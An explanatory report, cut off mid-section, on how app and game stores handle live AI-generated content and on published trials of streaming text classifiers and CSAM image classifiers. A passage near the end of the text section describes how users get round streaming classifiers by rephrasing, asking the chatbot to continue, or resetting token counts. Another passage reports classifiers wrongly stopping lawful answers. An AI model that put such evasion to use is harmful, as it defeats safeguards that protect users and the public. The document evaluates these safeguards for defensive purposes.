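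Payment processors, card networks and banks have their own rules, separate from the law, that also restrict what Valve can sell. In July 2025, Valve withdrew some adult games because they might have broken these rules, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Valve feared losing payment methods that customers needed for other purchases.

### What the disclosures reveal

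Public disclosures can be very short. In 2025, Call of Duty's was a single sentence: "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets." The developers of the shooter Arc Raiders wrote that they "may use procedural- and AI-based tools to assist with content creation". PCGamesN reports that the game used text-to-speech tools for its characters' voices, which a player couldn't tell from this disclosure. Both statements concern development, so the developers had no reason to mention safeguards during play.

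A developer whose account Apple was about to terminate described safeguards in much more detail in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum. The developer reported replacing Grok with Google's Gemini, adding a report button and restructuring the moderation team to make it independent. The next update would remove custom templates so that users could no longer edit the prompts. A declaration is more useful when it names something a reviewer can look for. Apple could check that the templates were gone by opening the app, but could hardly check the moderation team's independence that way.

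Counts of AI disclosures on Steam are of little use for measuring live generation because they combine pre-generated and live-generated content. By December 2026, 18,890 released Steam games had an AI disclosure, according to GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, up from the 7,818 titles in Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*. Of the games released in 2026, 41% had a disclosure. In the Japanese trade article *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, 松本 (2026) found that art was the most common use, which suggests that most disclosures concern pre-generated content.

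In an informal count in April 2024, Namidairo, a commenter on a technology forum, put the number of live-generated games at about 99 out of roughly 1,354 disclosures, or about 7%, counting demos and add-ons separately. The same share of GaugeDB's total would be about 1,400 games, but the share may have changed a good deal since then. Valve doesn't publish its own count. It also doesn't publish how many reports players make through the overlay or how many games it removes as a result, so outsiders can't tell how often reports lead to removals.

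Some developers don't disclose their use of AI. Pixel P&L's newsletter article *Nearly One in Five Top Steam Games Now Use AI* reports that fewer than half of 18 top games found to use AI had disclosed it on Steam. Developers have a commercial reason not to disclose it. The head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, says the label makes it "much, much, much harder" for a developer to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Others may disclose more than they need to. The blog article *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* argues that Valve's rules didn't require the remake's disclosure if everything in the finished game is "human-crafted", as its developers maintain.

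Live generation is probably harder to hide than an AI-generated texture, because players notice when a character answers whatever they type. The more serious problem is that a truthful declaration about safeguards can leave out how well they work. Valve's instructions specify no test, error rate or audit. A developer could truthfully write "we filter the model's output" whether the filter catches 99% of illegal outputs or 5%, and even if it also blocks half of the lawful dialogue.

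The declaration still records that the developer knew about the risk and claimed to have dealt with it, so the developer would struggle to plead ignorance later. If the developer described a filter that never existed, Valve can act on the false answer without deciding whether any output was illegal. But the declaration would do little to persuade an EU authority that the safeguards are adequate, because it contains no results.

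### Google Play, the Microsoft Store and the App Store

Google Play requires developers of apps that generate content with AI to include a way for users to report offensive content without leaving the app. These reports go to the developer, who should use them to improve filtering and moderation. The policy covers apps such as image generators and chatbots in which conversation is a central feature. Google also emphasises testing in its guidance to developers, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google updates AI app guidelines*.

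A developer who receives a report can change the filter and may have the logs to work out what went wrong, but has an incentive not to find a problem. Steam's overlay sends reports to Valve, which can remove the game but may not have the conversation that produced the output. Ideally, both would receive the report, so that the developer could fix the fault and the store could notice repeated complaints about the same game.

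The Microsoft Store's rule is mostly about disclosure. Neowin's *Microsoft Store policies updated with new rules on generative AI* reports that Policy 11.16 aims to make clear how an app uses live generative AI and what kind of output it produces. This is closer to Steam's survey than to Google's report button. Disclosure may help users decide whether to install an app, but it doesn't tell them how often the app generates illegal content.

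The safety section of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* has no separate rule for AI output. But MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple has threatened to remove apps such as Grok under its rule on user-generated content. That rule requires a filter, a way to report offensive content, timely responses, published contact information and the ability to block abusive users. Apple wrote it for social apps, and it fits chatbots imperfectly. Blocking helps against a user who keeps requesting illegal images, but not when the model produces one in response to an innocent request.

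In June 2026, Apple added that developers are responsible for removing content that breaks the rule. If Apple finds such content, it asks the developer to remove it and submit a plan for better compliance. It may then take the app down until the developer "can demonstrate improvements", which is closer to proof but is required only after a failure. Before release, developers must keep their servers running so that reviewers can try the app, and must describe new features specifically, since Apple rejects generic descriptions. A similar requirement for safeguards would rule out descriptions such as "we filter the model's output".

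The stores also ask users to report different things. Valve's button is for illegal content and Google's is for offensive content, while Apple's guidelines extend to content that is "just plain creepy". Even if all three companies published their report totals, these would not show which store had the most illegal output.

### Whether stores should ask for more

The best argument for a light approach is that the technology changes quickly. Valve acknowledges this in the survey instructions and invites developers to point out anything it has overlooked. A detailed technical standard written in January 2024 would address models that few developers would choose today, whereas an open question about safeguards still applies.

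Stricter checks would also be hard on small developers. According to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*, games that use AI account for 60–90% of the growth in monthly releases, and almost none of them make money. An outside audit could easily cost more than such a game earns. Delays hurt developers too. In a small poll for Probably Game's *Dealing with Steam Delays*, around 70% of responding developers said Valve's review backlog had affected their plans. If reviewers had to test every chatbot thoroughly, developers whose games contain no AI would also wait longer.

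The time and money needed for testing depend on how low a failure rate the developer has to show. At one cent per request, the 3,000 attempts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 would cost $30. A person who judges each answer in 30 seconds would need 25 hours, which is inconvenient but probably manageable for someone working alone. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take $3,000 and 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Software could do most of the judging, but someone would have to check the software. The developer might also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

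The case against the light approach is that it gives developers little reason to run even the short test. A developer who spends 25 hours on testing can give the same survey answer as one who does none. If the untested filter fails, Valve may learn of it only after a player sees the output and reports it.

Valve could improve on this without requiring an audit. It could ask which model and filter the game uses, how many requests the developer tested, how many produced illegal output, and when the test took place. A developer who had already run the tests could answer in a few minutes. Some developers would invent the numbers, but Valve could repeat a sample of the tests, and a false figure is easier to disprove than a vague assurance. Valve could publish only the totals, so that the details don't help people get around the filter.

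## Experiments on stopping text while it is being written

Valve doesn't ask developers for test results, but researchers have published some for text. Since 2025, several groups have built classifiers that read an answer while a language model is still writing it. They measured how many bad answers the classifiers stop, how early, and how many good answers they stop by mistake. In these experiments, "bad" nearly always means harmful rather than illegal, so the results are only indirect evidence about illegal output.

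Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that full detection either keeps the user waiting for the whole answer or lets them read it before the provider can withdraw it. Partial detection avoids both problems, but the classifier has to judge unfinished text.

Classifiers trained on complete answers are bad at judging text while it is being written. Li and colleagues trained one from the open-weight language model Qwen2.5-7B, and on complete answers it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. When they ran the same kind of classifier on answers as they were being written, it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones.

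Part of the reason is that a partial detector checks an answer many times, and a single false alarm can be enough to stop the answer. The chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer therefore depends on the number of checks as well as the error rate per check. If each check has a false positive rate of *a* and the errors are independent, the chance within *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. With *a* at 0.5%, that is 8% after 16 checks and 39% after 100. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring checks cover nearly the same text, so the chance usually grows more slowly than this.

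### Holding text back

A provider can make partial detection easier with a *buffer*, which holds back a window of recent text until the classifier has checked it. If the window is *W* tokens long, the model generates *v* tokens per second, and the check takes *D* seconds, then the first words appear about *W*/*v* + *D* seconds after the model starts writing.

For example, if a model generates 50 tokens a second and the application checks a 40-token window before showing any text, the window takes 40/50 = 0.8 seconds to fill. The check takes another 0.036 seconds, so the user sees the first words after about 0.84 seconds. Without the buffer, the first token would have appeared after 0.02 seconds.

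The generation speed matters as much as the size of the window. These are the waits for the window alone:

| Text held back | 20 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 40 tokens | 2 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| 200 tokens | 10 s | 4 s | 2 s |

Full detection amounts to using a window as long as the answer, so a user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second. Buffering mostly delays the start of an answer. The answer can finish almost as soon as it would without buffering, because the application releases whatever remains in the window when the model stops.

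A buffer can't stop text that has already left it. Frost (2026) shows this in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* with a much simpler filter that looks for fixed patterns. Each rule has two parts, and the filter acts once it has found both. In one example, the parts are the words "color" and "shape". The filter releases "color" because it is harmless alone. When "shape" arrives, the filter withholds it and ends the stream, but the user already has "color".

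In more than 100,000 test cases, both versions of Frost's filter always made the same decision as a slower reference version. No classifier in this section is nearly as reliable. But the test only established that the filter applies its rules correctly, and a user can get past them by choosing other words. Frost presents the filter as a backstop and makes no claim about the safety of the text it lets through.

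### Counting harmful tokens

To train a classifier for partial detection, researchers need examples that mark where an answer turns harmful. Li and colleagues made these labels automatically for FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each one as harmful or harmless. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in the harmful sentences as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "but". The labels are crude, since "neighbour" would count as a harmful word in a sentence about poisoning a neighbour's dog.

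They used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a language model with a scoring layer in place of its usual output. During training, a second scorer judged the complete answer, and the training penalised the monitor if the answer was harmful but none of its tokens were. This was meant to teach the token scores something about where an answer was heading. Only the token scorer is active when the monitor is in use. It gives each new token a score *c* between 0 and 1, and it stops the answer as soon as

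(number of tokens so far with *c* ≥ *θ*) ≥ *k*.

For the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, the threshold *θ* was 0.7 and *k* was 4. On FineHarm's test set, this version caught 97.2% of the harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones. It needed only the first 18% of an answer on average. A version with 0.5 billion parameters, which takes much less computing power to run beside a chatbot, did nearly as well. It caught 95.2% of the harmful answers and wrongly stopped 3.9% of the harmless ones.

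A provider can adjust the monitor's strictness by changing *k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

The count never goes down, so the monitor could wrongly stop long answers. Suppose it wrongly marks one harmless token in 1,000, at random, and *k* is 4. It would almost never stop a harmless answer of 200 tokens, but it would stop about 14% of harmless 2,000-token stories and 73% of 5,000-token ones. Counting only the marks in the last few hundred tokens would reduce the problem.

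FineHarm is also an easier test than it looks, because about 99% of its harmful answers follow a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of its harmless answers. A rule that blocked every answer to a harmful prompt, without reading the answer, would therefore have a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 37%. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier had almost the same rates on unfinished answers, which may be a coincidence. The monitor does far better than this rule, but it also reads the prompt, which may be one reason it can stop answers so early.

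The monitor did much worse on other test sets. Its *F1* averaged 74.5% on three sets of answers in *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared with about 97% for harmful answers on FineHarm. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single figure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which averaged 84.3%, although nearly all of its lead came from one set. The streaming classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team averaged between 74.6% and 77.0% on the same sets, so much of the monitor's drop is probably due to differences in how harm is defined across the sets, not to a fault specific to the monitor.

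### Scoring every token at three levels

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team's classifier, also scores every token, but its training labels mark a single point where an answer becomes unsafe. To find that point, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) cut an unsafe answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If the team's classifier for complete answers flagged at least 85% of the continuations, the token became a candidate. Another model then had to classify the text up to that token as already unsafe. The team labeled the first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe.

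The second test is needed because models may continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without it, the classifier might learn to flag phrases such as "Sure, here is".

The classifier labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether the text is safe, or that its safety depends on the context. A provider can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). In the team's tests, the classifier flagged an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row.

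Judging unfinished text lowered scores only slightly on these tests. Across seven English sets of answers, the version with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for its counterpart that reads complete answers. Both averages are somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues counted whichever mode scored better on each set, while a provider has to choose a mode before knowing the results.

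They also tested the classifier's timing on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The classifier first flagged the text within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well when the text included a model's reasoning before the answer, because such reasoning tends to be long and informal. In about two-thirds of those cases, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

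Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the answer. Its sibling model has to reprocess the answer from the beginning at every check. If it checked a 3,200-token answer every 32 tokens, it would process about 160,000 tokens, or about fifty times the length of the answer.

A safeguard can also make the model try again, which is more useful than ending the conversation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined the classifier with a 40-token buffer and software that went back and regenerated text the classifier had flagged, up to five times. They tested this on a small chatbot with mostly harmful prompts. The share of answers rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with one automated judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% with another. The two ratings therefore give quite different estimates of the share of answers that were still unsafe,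 about 14% and 4%. Retries added an average delay of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### Predicting how an answer will continue

Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to flag text once it is already unsafe. StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) present in *Predict, Don't React*, is meant to flag it earlier. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing dangerous has appeared yet, but most of the likely continuations are dangerous.

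They trained StreamGuard to predict this risk. For a given unfinished answer, four language models each wrote four continuations, and a classifier gave each completed answer a harm score *h* between 0 and 1. The training target was the average:

*v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16.

The continuations are needed only for training. In use, StreamGuard estimates *v* directly from the text so far, and it stops the answer after two unsafe predictions in a row. Kavumba and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers. They also used XSTest, a set with harmless answers that share many words with harmful ones:

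| | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B (strict) | StreamGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Stopped later | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never stopped | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False positives on XSTest | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. This is a real improvement, but StreamGuard's training may explain part of it. A Qwen team classifier scored the continuations used to train StreamGuard, so StreamGuard learned that team's definition of harm before being evaluated on the same team's test.

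The timing figures are also less impressive than they seem, because in 91% of the 813 answers the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence. A classifier that stopped every answer at the first word would be on time in every case. Fang and colleagues looked for premature stops in 300 answers in which people had marked the unsafe words. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop before the first of those words. Stopping early protects the user when the answer is about to turn harmful, but it suggests that the classifiers react partly to the subject, which they would also do when the answer is harmless.

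A more basic drawback of prediction is that nobody can tell which of the stopped answers would have turned out harmless, because the model never finished them. If *v* is 0.8 and the estimate is accurate, about one in five of the answers that StreamGuard stops at that point would have been harmless. A provider that wanted to show a regulator how much illegal text it had prevented would have only the lawful text written before each answer was stopped.

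StreamGuard is fast enough for live use. On a high-end graphics processor, the version with 8 billion parameters took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a chatbot of the same size took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, so the decision arrives just before the next token. But a classifier as large as the chatbot roughly doubles the computing needed. The version with 1 billion parameters took 3.2 milliseconds and missed 5.5% of the unsafe answers, so most providers would probably choose a version closer to that size.

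### Checking a sentence at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning to judge, so their classifier, also called SentGuard, checks the text so far at the end of each sentence. During the check, the chatbot writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The user sees only text that has passed.

The training data came from about 9,000 conversations, which Yu and colleagues cut off at various points to make roughly 60,000 examples. They took more examples from around the sentence where an answer first became unsafe. At the end of each sentence *i*, the rule is to block the text if

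*P*(unsafe | prompt, sentences 1 to *i*) ≥ *η*,

where *η* is a threshold. In the experiments, SentGuard gave a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe, and "uncertain" also counted as a reason to block.

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, or about 20 tokens. The average "sentence" is only about ten tokens long because the software cuts the text at commas as well as full stops, even inside decimal numbers and web addresses.

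They ran Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same tests. These are the results on the four sets that other researchers had made:

| Test set | Caught within two pieces: Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Caught within two pieces: SentGuard | False positives: Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | False positives: SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 83.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 98.3% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
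| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 88.7% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

SentGuard was faster on every set, and much faster on WildGuardTest. It had fewer false positives on BeaverTails but slightly more on XSTest and WildGuardTest. The two experiments measured different things, so their figures don't show whether SentGuard would also beat StreamGuard. Qwen3Guard-Stream was tested in both, and its false positive rate on XSTest was 3.8% in one and 4.6% in the other.

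Running the checks in parallel with the writing saves most of the delay. If an answer has *N* tokens in *M* pieces, the extra time until the answer is complete is

(*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D*.

The middle term is how much longer a check takes than writing the next piece. Yu and colleagues used an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and 36 milliseconds per check. At 50 tokens a second, the chatbot takes 200 milliseconds to write a piece. Every check but the last finishes while it is still writing, so the whole answer is only 36 milliseconds late. Pausing the chatbot for each check would have added 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fall behind the writing, and the formula gives a delay of 107 milliseconds. The user still waits for the first piece, which adds about 200 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second.

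Training SentGuard took two hours on one graphics processor, which even a small developer could afford. But SentGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the provider has to run it on every piece of every answer. Some newer classifiers are much smaller because they reuse what another model has already computed. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before release with only 16 million trained parameters. *PGuard* (2026) adds a streaming classifier to an existing model without changing that model. As Kavumba and colleagues point out, classifiers that read a chatbot's internal signals depend on the particular chatbot. A game studio that rents its chatbot from another company usually can't access those signals.

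### Lawful answers that the classifiers stop

The false positive rates of 4% or 5% on XSTest would be very high for a live service. At 4.5%, the hypothetical service with 10 million outputs a day would stop 450,000 lawful answers each day. The real number would probably be much lower, since XSTest consists of cases that are easy to confuse and most users ask about other things. None of these experiments measured the false positive rate on a service's ordinary traffic.

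SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream each wrongly objected to about 15% of the safe answers on Safe-RLHF. Yu and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, to judge the same answers as they were being written. It wrongly objected to 29% of the safe answers on Safe-RLHF and 25% on BeaverTails.

Classifiers that do well on complete answers can be especially prone to false alarms on unfinished ones. On SentGuard's own test set, the Qwen team's classifier for complete answers had an F1 of 95.3% when it checked each whole answer once, but it wrongly stopped 45% of the safe answers when it checked them piece by piece.

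*FreoStream* (2026) attributes such mistakes to missing context, since a streaming classifier can't yet see the words that would show a sensitive passage to be harmless. Fang and colleagues also blame training on token labels, which they think teaches classifiers to react to isolated keywords. Both explanations are plausible. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent classifiers from reacting to keywords alone by pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake".

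Stopping a lawful answer halfway can be worse than refusing to answer. Suppose a parent asks what to do after a child swallows bleach, and the answer stops after saying what not to do. A refusal at the start would at least have sent the parent elsewhere. The benchmarks count either outcome as one false positive.

### Other languages

Qwen3Guard-Stream supports 119 languages and dialects. Zhao and colleagues report that, in strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter version had fairly similar F1 scores on answers across languages, with 76.6% in English, 75.5% in Chinese, 73.0% in Japanese and an average of 74.3% across eight less common languages. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 76.1% in English but 67.8% in Japanese.

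The differences were larger for prompts. In strict mode, the smallest version scored 91.1% on English prompts and averaged 61.5% across 30 less common languages, while the largest scored 92.6% and 81.9%. A developer who picks the small version to save money may therefore unknowingly give users in some countries much weaker protection.

Much of the training data in other languages was machine-translated, and so were most of the Chinese tests. Translations seldom contain the slang or local insults that people use, so the scores may overstate performance on everyday speech. The experiments with the Streaming Content Monitor, StreamGuard and SentGuard don't give results by language, so the good English figures may not hold in other languages.

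### Harmful is not the same as illegal

The answers in the test sets aren't labelled as legal or illegal. Qwen3Guard sorts harmful output into eight categories, and SentGuard uses the same eight. The "unethical acts" category explicitly includes bias, insults and other behaviour that isn't illegal, and the sexual content category covers much lawful adult material. Neither classifier has a separate category for CSAM, so the overall scores don't measure how well they would detect sexual text about children.

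The category "non-violent illegal acts" covers advice about illegal conduct, such as an explanation of how burglars open locks, even though publishing that explanation is lawful in most places. Conversely, a false statement that a named person is a burglar may be illegal defamation, but the classifier cannot determine whether the statement is false.

A classifier can therefore score well at detecting harmful text but very badly at detecting illegal text. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful answers, of which 50 are illegal in the country concerned. A classifier with a recall of 95% misses 50 of the 1,000 answers, and its recall is the same whether those 50 are all illegal or all lawful.

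Scores also depend on whose rules the test follows. On the answers in a Chinese test set about politically sensitive topics, made by Zhao and colleagues, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had an F1 of 90.9% in strict mode and 70.5% in loose mode, while WildGuard, another open classifier, scored 17.7%. WildGuard does well on many other sets, so it probably wasn't built to enforce those rules. Strict and loose modes don't correspond to the laws of any two countries, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may not account for regional law.

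A better test would cover one offence in one country. For encouraging suicide in England and Wales, for example, people who know the Suicide Act could label answers as encouraging suicide, discussing it or trying to comfort someone. Such a dataset would be expensive for its size, and lawyers would disagree about some of the labels. But it would give a regulator a recall figure for something the law prohibits, and a false positive rate for the lawful answers closest to it.

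The share of harmful answers in the tests is also unrealistic. About 44% of the answers in FineHarm are harmful, as are all 813 in the Qwen team's timing test, whereas illegal output on a real service may be as rare as in the base-rate example. The harmful answers may also be unusual, because safety-trained chatbots seldom produce them and Li and colleagues got many of theirs from a model without such training. On a real service, illegal text is more likely to come from a safety-trained chatbot that a user has persuaded to write it, perhaps by asking for a story, and it may be harder to recognise.

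Finally, the answers in these sets are fixed, so the experiments don't test the classifier against someone trying to get past it. A real user can learn from each attempt, and streaming makes this easier because the point where an answer breaks off shows roughly which words caused the problem. The user can then rephrase the request or ask the chatbot to continue from the last sentence. If the classifier counts harmful tokens separately for each answer, starting a new answer also resets the count. Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrasing and obfuscation may defeat their classifier, and *FreoStream* lists weakness against such attacks as a general problem of streaming classifiers. Red-teaming, in which people are paid to attack a system, is a better way to measure how often a determined attacker succeeds.

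## Trials of classifiers for images, voice and video

Classifying images is usually easier than classifying text, because the classifier can check the finished picture. Some published image results also concern CSAM specifically, whereas the text benchmarks mix illegal and lawful material. Live voice and interactive video are closer to streamed text, since the classifier has to work on unfinished output.

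### Why fingerprints can't catch new images

Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known CSAM. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so services use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image is shrunk or compressed. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces each image to a 256-bit hash, and a common setting treats two images as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ.

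The 256-bit hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be √(256 × ¼) = 8 bits, so a difference of 31 bits would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Chance matches are therefore extremely rare, which makes hash matching reliable for finding copies. But it can't recognise a new picture of the same kind of abuse, and an image generator tends to produce a new picture even when a request is repeated exactly.

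According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) offers a hash list of CSAM made with generative AI. A service can use it to recognise a file that someone has already found, for instance when a user uploads the file for editing. But the list always lags behind new images. The IWF, a British hotline for reports of CSAM, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Adding an image to the list helps other services block copies of it, but doesn't prevent a generator from making new ones.

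ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that services need classifiers as well as hash matching. A classifier flags images based on what they show, so it can catch images that nobody has seen before, but it makes many more mistakes than hash matching.

### The checks around a generated image

ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses two models for its checks. A language model refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies. A safety model that can reason about both text and pictures then checks the prompt and any uploads before generation, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

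The safety model has to assess the prompt and the photograph together. A holiday photo of a colleague is lawful, and "make the fabric transparent" is a reasonable request for a picture of curtains, but using that prompt with the colleague's photo is a request for non-consensual intimate material.

OpenAI tested the whole sequence with prompts designed to produce policy-breaking images. Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI compared both with the previous version:

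| | Safe image | Blocked | Policy-breaking image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The last column is a share of all prompts, most of which led to a safe picture. For Sunburst, about 23% of prompts did not, and the safeguards blocked about 95% of those. The 95% figure probably overestimates recall a little, because OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as an unsafe image prevented, even when the service refused the request before generating a picture that could be checked.

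The improvement on Images 2.0 may also be due to chance, since none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant by OpenAI's own analysis. The results for individual categories are even less certain because the samples are small. For sexual content, the share of policy-breaking images shown fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst, but the published percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean a drop from four images to one. Both new models scored 0% for extremism, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 7% would have no failures on 39 prompts about 6% of the time.

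The results don't include a separate rate for CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. The sexual category covers sexual policy violations in general, and OpenAI groups compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and other material. Every prompt was meant to produce a prohibited image, so the test doesn't measure how often the service blocks ordinary requests. An automated system judged the images, which OpenAI acknowledges may have led to errors.

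### OpenAI's classifier for CSAM

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that other organisations can use to find CSAM. OpenAI announced the release, along with other measures, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The model card published with the classifier (OpenAI, 2026) covers its data, training, evaluation and limitations. According to ROOST, this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

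A company can't simply collect CSAM to train a classifier, because possessing it is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Such data matches the legal category about as closely as a training set can. But past cases include only material that somebody found. If people and existing tools tend to overlook certain kinds of abuse, the data may contain few examples of them, and a test on the same data wouldn't reveal the gap.

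The card also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images. Without it, copies of one picture could be in both the training data and the test data. The classifier could then score well by recognising pictures it had already seen, which hash matching does better.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on a fixed set of labelled images, and online. The best-known results come from images that people uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would find nearly as many abusive images as before while sending 48% fewer images to human reviewers, according to AiSeek's news summary *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Flags were also about twice as likely to be correct as before.

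These two figures describe the same result. If the old system flags 1,000 images and 100 of them are abusive, its precision is 10%. If the new one flags 520 and finds the same number of abusive images, its precision is 19%, nearly twice as high. But a rise from 40% to 77% would fit the figures equally well, so an outsider can't work out from them how often a flag is right.

They don't give recall either. To measure recall on uploads, someone would have to count the abusive images that went unflagged, which would mean searching a large sample of ordinary users' pictures for something very rare. The systems may also have found different images, even if they found "nearly the same number". If each finds some that the other misses, a provider that can afford more reviewers might do better to run both.

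The saving is still worthwhile, because at 30 seconds an image, reviewing 480 fewer images saves four hours of work that Rodriguez and colleagues note can damage people's mental health. A service with a fixed number of reviewers could use the time to lower the threshold and catch more illegal images.

This result is about uploads, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT would have generated CSAM or how many of those pictures the classifier would have stopped. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban would want a test more like the Images 2.5 one, which followed requests through to the finished picture, but with CSAM failures counted separately.

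### Whose abuse the classifier misses

The most worrying result that Rodriguez and colleagues report in the model card is that the main detection signal flagged 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 images tagged as showing Black children, about two and a half to four times the 97 to 155 it would miss for each of the other groups.

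A provider can't easily correct this by changing the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the images tagged as Black, but it would also flag more lawful images of every group. A separate threshold for each group would require software to guess the race of every child, which would introduce more errors. More and better training examples would probably work better, although OpenAI depends on other organisations for the data.

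Rodriguez and colleagues don't treat the gap as peculiar to OpenAI, since earlier research found similar disparities in other moderation tools. Rival developers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes the gap harder to explain. A classifier trained on other data, such as the UK's police database of abuse images, might have a different pattern of errors.

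ROOST adds that performance is weaker for images of the youngest children. The classifier can't be mistaking these children for adults, as it might with teenagers, so the cause must be something else, perhaps a shortage of examples. The weakness matters especially for AI-generated material, because the images the IWF found in 2026 included some of children under two.

Some of the praise for the card comes from people connected to the release. ROOST worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into Coop, its free software for reviewing flagged content, and Camille François of ROOST is a co-author of the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. The results are OpenAI's own. OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detection, and ROOST has started researching how accurate the available tools are.

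### The separate signal for AI-generated images

The classifier separately assesses whether an image may be an AI-generated depiction of abuse. AiSeek reports that this can help reviewers decide which images to look at first. One possible reason to prioritise apparent photographs is that they may show a child who is being abused now.

An AI-generated picture can have a real victim. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains that some of this material shows invented children, while some is made by altering innocent photographs of real ones. Thorn sells a rival classifier, but the distinction is uncontroversial. Google tags AI-generated files in its reports to NCMEC, but does not treat the tag as a final decision about whether the harm was real. Over one 30-day period, it tagged roughly 50,000 files, about 6% of those analysed. If reviewers put all such files at the bottom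 of the queue, they would delay some cases with an identifiable child.

The signal is of little use to a service that checks its own output, because the provider already knows that its model made the picture. Such a service needs the main signal to work on AI-generated images, and the model card reports that signal's performance on both these images and photographs.

### Why precision falls in production

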